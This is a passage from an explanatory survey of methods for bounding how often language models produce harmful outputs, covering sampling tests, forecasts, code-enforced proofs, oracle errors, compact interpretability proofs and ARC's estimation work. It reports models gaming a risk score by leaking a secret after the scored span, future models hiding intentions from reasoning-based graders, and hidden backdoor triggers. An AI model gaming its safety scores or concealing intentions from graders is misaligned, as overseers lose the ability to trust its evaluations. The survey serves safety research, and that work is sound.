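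The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, but it can fail even when they do. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) used toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to forecast the highest probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

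One possible reason is that the test missed a rare type of prompt. In another experiment, optimized attack prompts made up 0.32% of the total. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that, if the deployment is large enough, two prompt distributions can differ by any amount in their worst cases even when they are almost identical by standard measures.

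To fix this, they train the model until the forecast becomes accurate, which reduced the squared error about 60-fold in the attack experiment. They warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking a secret after the part of the reply that the score covers. When they checked longer replies, the trained model leaked nothing.

### The methods side by side

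The table compares these methods with two tree searches and with proofs that let the model output anything. (Other methods estimate rare outputs from a network's activations or weights.)

| Method | Access needed | Prompts covered | Response length | Smallest probability reached | Role of the oracle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Responses | Any distribution one can sample | Any | 3/n after n clean trials | Judges every sample | Confidence bound |
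| Steered substitute, Angell and colleagues | Weights | One at a time | Whole answers | About 10⁻⁴ with a check, far lower without | Classifier judges every sample | Estimate |
| RareTrap, Eshra and colleagues | Responses | Random token strings | 20,000 tokens or more | About 10⁻⁴ | A formula measures length or repetition | Estimate |
| C3LLM, Wang and colleagues | Responses | Random conversations from 100 questions | Several answers | 0.07 with 50 conversations | GPT-4o judges every response | Confidence bound |
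| Forecast, Jones and colleagues | Token probabilities or many samples | New prompts like the tested ones | Mostly one fixed sentence | Worst prompt among up to 1,000 times as many | Mostly a fixed text or keyword | Estimate |
| Two-sided search, *BEAVER* | Token probabilities | One at a time | 16 to 32 tokens | About 0.01 at best on the longer tasks | Judges every complete response | Sound bounds from both sides |
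| Harm search, Nazeri and colleagues | Weights | One at a time | Up to 128 tokens | Below 10⁻³⁰, as a lower bound only | Judges partial responses too | Sound lower bound |
| Model may output anything | Code around the model | All | Any | 0 for actions the code forbids | Must be a rule that code can check | Sound upper bound |

### When a proof is worth more than a test

A proof is clearly better when ordinary software can prevent the harm. The payment limit on the bill-paying agent, for example, holds for every invoice, including those an attacker writes after studying the system. No number of test days without a failure can show that, because the attacker's invoice need not resemble any of the test invoices. A proof is also better when the bound must be very small. Lowering a bound from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² by sampling takes a million times as many trials, whereas a proof that the code never allows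 an action takes the same work whatever the target.

Tests usually reveal more than proofs about what the model itself chooses to do. The payment proof doesn't distinguish an agent that pays the wrong person once a year from one that does so three times a day, but a few hundred test payments would. Tests also handle long responses better, since a judge can read 5,000 tokens almost as well as 30, while a tree search for a useful upper bound becomes impractical after a few dozen. At a loose threshold such as 10%, tests often need less computation too, as the comparison with *BEAVER* showed.

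Tests can also run the real system, including its bugs. A proof covers a description of the system, which can be wrong in the way OpenAI's simulation was when its software differed from the production software. However, a valid proof avoids the risk of passing by luck, which remains with a test. For most agents, it makes sense to prove what the surrounding code guarantees and test the rest.

### Errors that tests and proofs share

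Neither method corrects for testing on the wrong prompts, and the paraphrases of the StrongREJECT questions show how much the wording alone can matter. Sampling prompts from real use helps with ordinary users, but only until their habits change. Outsiders have no access to private conversation logs and must use older public ones. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 when based on WildChat, compared with 1.75 when based on recent private data.

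A faulty oracle is harder to notice. If it misses 30% of harmful responses at random, a bound of 10⁻⁶ on the rate of flagged responses still limits the true rate of harm to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, a small change. But misses are rarely random. An oracle that can't reliably classify Welsh text may miss all harm in Welsh, in which case neither 3 million more trials nor an exhaustive search would reveal that harm.

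False alarms limit how low an upper bound can go. If an oracle flags one harmless response in a thousand, every bound stays above about 0.001, whether it comes from a test or a proof. People can review the 3,000 false alarms from a test of 3 million responses, but they can't check the other 2,997,000 for missed harm. They can instead estimate the oracle's miss rate by running it on known harmful responses, provided those resemble the ones the model would produce.

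Deception is especially hard to detect because OpenAI's graders often rely on the model's written reasoning. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. OpenAI runs the same graders again after release. Comparing the rates before and after release reveals changes in prompts or software, but not behavior that the graders miss both times.

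## Using a network's internals to estimate rare outputs

Sampling reveals a failure only if the failure appears in the sample, and a tree search has to work through the responses one by one. A language model's behavior on any given text depends only on its weights, the learned numbers used in each forward pass. Someone who understood how the model uses its weights might be able to calculate its expected harm directly, much as one can calculate that the sum of two dice averages seven without rolling them. Researchers have produced proofs this way for very small networks, and estimates without guarantees for somewhat larger ones.

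### How an explanation shortens a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained tiny transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and the copies answered 99.92% of all possible inputs correctly on average. They then tried to prove lower bounds on this accuracy. The same kind of theorem could bound the probability of a harmful output, because it works with any formally defined score.

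There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy. To use less computation, Gross and colleagues reverse-engineered the network. It gives each number a weight, called attention, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 when the number increases by one. It then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their weights, so it nearly always outputs the largest.

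Because the network takes a weighted average, it must be right on a complicated input if it is right on a set of simpler ones. The simpler inputs keep the largest number and the last one, and use at most one other value. For the input 5, 9, 40, 12, they include 5, 5, 40, 12 and 9, 9, 40, 12. That leaves about 87,000 combinations of largest, last and other number to check.

Still shorter proofs use more of the explanation, for instance by treating all sufficiently small numbers alike because they get so little attention. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof assumes the worst. These are four of the 102 proof strategies, with results averaged over the 151 networks:

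| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy at least | Error rate at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 0.0008 |
| Check the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 0.298 |
| The same without one refinement | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 0.651 |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The last column matters more for a harm guarantee, and there the second proof overstates the error rate almost sixtyfold. Testing a hundred random inputs would usually give a tighter bound. Such a test has a 92% chance of finding no errors, which would put the error rate below 3% with 95% confidence.

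Among proofs of the same length, the bounds were tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. But small deviations from the explanation can make a bound worthless when they combine. The attention weights come from a product of four matrices, each of which is close to one simple pattern plus some noise. The noise in the product is small, but a proof that simplifies each matrix separately and assumes the leftover noise combines in the worst possible way sets a limit on the error that is orders of magnitude too high, which makes the accuracy bound worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such noise doesn't build up. Their network had only one layer, while large language models have dozens.

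### Compact proofs since 2024

Researchers have since obtained useful bounds for networks that do modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face) and more general group operations, though *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes such proofs as still limited to small models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which reviews the research on these bounds, calls writing the proofs by hand the main obstacle to larger models. That obstacle looks temporary after the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Noise without a short explanation looks like a more lasting obstacle, since an AI system can't write a short argument that doesn't exist.

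Some researchers try to prove narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) modifies networks to make them easier to check, for example by replacing an attention mechanism with a short symbolic program. A solver can then confirm that this part of the network makes the same decisions as a reference program on a stated set of inputs. The paper explicitly doesn't aim to verify arbitrary language models end to end.

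*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies that an attention mechanism found on one input to GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, persists on nearby inputs. The certificates loosen as the network's internal dimension grows. At layer 1 of GPT-2, the gap is 30.2 percentage points, mostly because the method keeps only 128 of 6,144 terms in one step. Even a tight certificate of this kind would give no information about how often the model does harm.

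### Giving up certainty

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, now pursues estimates instead. Mathematicians often know roughly how large something is without being able to prove it. For example, near e^N, where N is one billion, about one whole number in a billion is prime, so the next trillion numbers should contain about 1,000 primes. Mathematicians can be quite confident that the count is between 500 and 2,000, but proving even that may require an impossibly long calculation.

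Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) applies the idea to catastrophes. Suppose an output is catastrophic exactly when it meets three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, whereas measuring the conditions separately would take about three million.

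This estimate relies on the assumption that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the probability would be 10⁻⁶ and the estimate would be a trillion times too low. ARC treats independence as a default that the estimator drops once it is given an argument that the conditions are connected. The quality of the estimate therefore depends on whether anyone has supplied such an argument.

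*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines what rules such an estimator should follow. Its example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no further information, each digit's expected value is 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Calculating the digit for √101 gives 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, which brings it back to 90. After all twenty digits have been calculated, the estimate is the exact sum, 78.

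To be consistent, the estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it predicts that the next argument will raise its estimate on average, its current estimate should already be higher. Before anyone computes the digit for √101, the estimator must therefore predict that its next estimate will be 90 on average. Christiano and colleagues also want the estimate to stay within any proven range.

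These rules for updating don't guarantee accuracy. The estimator in the example satisfied them, yet its initial estimate was 12 too high. There is also no general algorithm yet that satisfies them. Christiano and colleagues showed that a related accuracy requirement is computationally intractable for one fairly simple problem, estimating the expected product of several correlated normal variables, at least for estimators of a simple linear form.

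A "mechanistic" estimator, in ARC's sense, may never rely on the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose it runs a network on 100 of the 2^n possible inputs, gets an output of 1 every time, and has only an argument that the average should be 0. According to ARC, it should then estimate the average as 100/2^n. If an output of 1 meant harm, it would estimate the risk as near zero after 100 harmful outputs in 100 runs. ARC expects a short explanation to exist if the network really does always output 1, but until someone finds it, plain sampling is far safer.

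### Rare tokens in small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on trained transformers with one, two and four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's most likely next token when the input was random text, such as strings of Spanish tokens or hexadecimal characters. For each model and each of eight kinds of text, they chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They measured these probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs but allowed each method only 65,536, too few for plain sampling to find most targets even once.

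Two of the methods used importance sampling, with substitute distributions that favored texts likely to produce the target. The alternative, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find any such text. Its main version works as follows:

1. Run the model on ordinary random texts and record the 512 internal numbers from which it computes its final token scores.
2. Split each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across the runs.
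3. Assume that the parts are independent, so that any first part can occur with any second part. With 65,536 records, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones.
4. Report the share of artificial records that would produce the target token.

Both importance sampling methods beat activation extrapolation, which beat plain sampling. A cruder extrapolation, which fitted a bell curve to the target's score, was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's estimates with a formula fitted to other tokens whose true probabilities they knew. This adjustment is fair when comparing methods, but someone estimating the probability of an unknown catastrophe may have no such tokens.

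Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the behavior. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but treating the hash as random gives the probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶. A secret trigger phrase in a model might be just as hard to find. Extrapolation might also be hard in that case, since ordinary texts may show no trace of the trigger.

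The experiment covered only single tokens that the model chose without randomness, after texts whose tokens were independent of one another. This is very different from a model writing a harmful plan or a paragraph of instructions.

### Passing a distribution through the layers

In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC showed that an estimate made without running any samples can be more efficient than sampling for one class of networks (*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*). They studied multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, which are simpler than transformers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then replaces negative results with zero. The task is to estimate the network's average output when its inputs are random numbers drawn from a bell curve.

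The method carries a description of the whole distribution from layer to layer. For example, two neurons might each receive an independent bell-curve input with mean 0 and variance 1. Each neuron replaces negative values with zero, so its output has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. A neuron in the next layer then subtracts one output from the other, so its input has mean 0 and variance 0.682. Both values are exact apart from rounding. If that input also followed a bell curve, the neuron's average output would be 0.399 × √0.682 = 0.329.

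The true value is 0.282, so the estimate is 17% too high. The input isn't quite a bell curve, because both outputs are zero a quarter of the time. Wu and colleagues reduce this error by tracking cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution. The first two orders are the means and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. Greater width also reduces the error, because a neuron that adds hundreds of weakly related outputs receives an input much closer to a bell curve than a neuron that subtracts one output from another.

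For networks of fixed depth with n neurons per layer, sampling needs about 1/ε² forward passes of about n² operations each to reach a typical error of ε. The main theorem shows that the new method takes time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n faster, provided ε is no larger than about 1/n. The proof assumes independent random weights and a smooth (polynomial) activation function instead of one that cuts off at zero. It bounds the squared error averaged over all such networks, so the estimate for any particular network can be off by more than ε in either direction.

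The experiments used the cut-off at zero and 256 neurons per layer, and compared the method with sampling at an equal number of arithmetic operations. With two hidden layers, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling, and with four, 10 to 100 times less. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimized the code.

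The results for rare events are more relevant to harm. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a neuron's value exceeds 3, with a computation budget equivalent to about 5,695 samples. With that budget, sampling is useless for probabilities well below 1/5,695, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. The new method had a typical error under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/5,695, and it outperformed all the alternatives tested down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times smaller.

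### Deep networks and trained networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then opened the problem to the public. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that the methods "break down as the depth grows" and invites contestants to improve on them by any means, including sampling. The first full phase, in summer 2026, used random networks with 32 layers. One contestant's write-up, *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, reports that passing means and covariances through the layers gave about seven times the squared error of 5,000 plain samples.

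*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, found that refined sampling beat every method that relied on cumulants alone. With third-order cumulants, ARC's method had a 46-fold advantage over sampling at four layers but only a 1.3-fold advantage at 32. Several teams got better results from the layer-by-layer calculation when they used it to correct their samples. The top entries were much more accurate than anything in the survey, but by mid-August the teams behind them had not explained their methods.

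Training is a bigger problem than depth. The method relies on random weights to keep the higher-order cumulants small, but a network with random weights does nothing useful or dangerous. Training could produce a neuron that fires only when ten particular features of a text occur together, and a method that tracks relations among three or four quantities at a time can miss it completely. A hidden trigger for harmful behavior could take this form.

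The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) proposed remedy is "advice", a description of the structure that training has put into the network. A second algorithm would update this advice after every training step. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. It also says the algorithm should run during training because cryptographers believe no feasible analysis can reveal how some finished code works, and the same may be true of finished weights. If so, an outside assessor who receives only the finished model would have no way to produce the advice.

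Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that nobody can yet predict how often a model like GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated math problems by analyzing its internals. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

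### What would count as progress on a language model

For compact proofs, a convincing first result would be an upper bound on the probability of one token, such as "delete" from the mail agent, over every prompt that fits a given template. The proof would have to take much less computation than running all the prompts. It would also have to compete with testing, where n forward passes give a confidence bound of about 3/n. A somewhat looser bound would still be useful because it is certain. But for a target of 10⁻⁶, the proof's total slack must stay below 10⁻⁶, and it was already 0.046 in the one-layer network that finds the largest of four numbers. Bounds for whole responses would be even harder to prove, because each sampled token becomes part of the next input.

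Researchers would need to test how accurate an estimator is, and especially how often its estimates are too low. Suppose they tried it on 300 randomly chosen behaviors of trained language models, with true probabilities known from very large samples, and no estimate was more than ten times too low. By the rule of three, they could say with 95% confidence that the estimator is more than ten times too low on fewer than 1% of behaviors chosen in the same way. Multiplying a new estimate by ten would then give an upper estimate with some statistical support.

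That support would not extend far beyond the tested cases. Wu and Hilton needed billions of runs to check probabilities near 10⁻⁹ for a single token, so trusting an estimate of 10⁻¹² for a whole response would mean assuming that errors don't grow as events become rarer. The test set would also need to include deliberately hidden behaviors, because a model with a hidden trigger may have little in common with one that rarely outputs a certain Spanish word.

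An unreliable estimate can still help guide a search. The search by Nazeri and colleagues uses the model's activations only to decide where to look, so its bound holds even if the activations point to the wrong places. ARC wants to do something more ambitious and train models to lower their estimated probability of catastrophe. This training would reward any change that lowers the estimate, including changes that exploit the estimator's mistakes, so the estimator's accuracy on other models would no longer be good evidence of its accuracy on the trained model.
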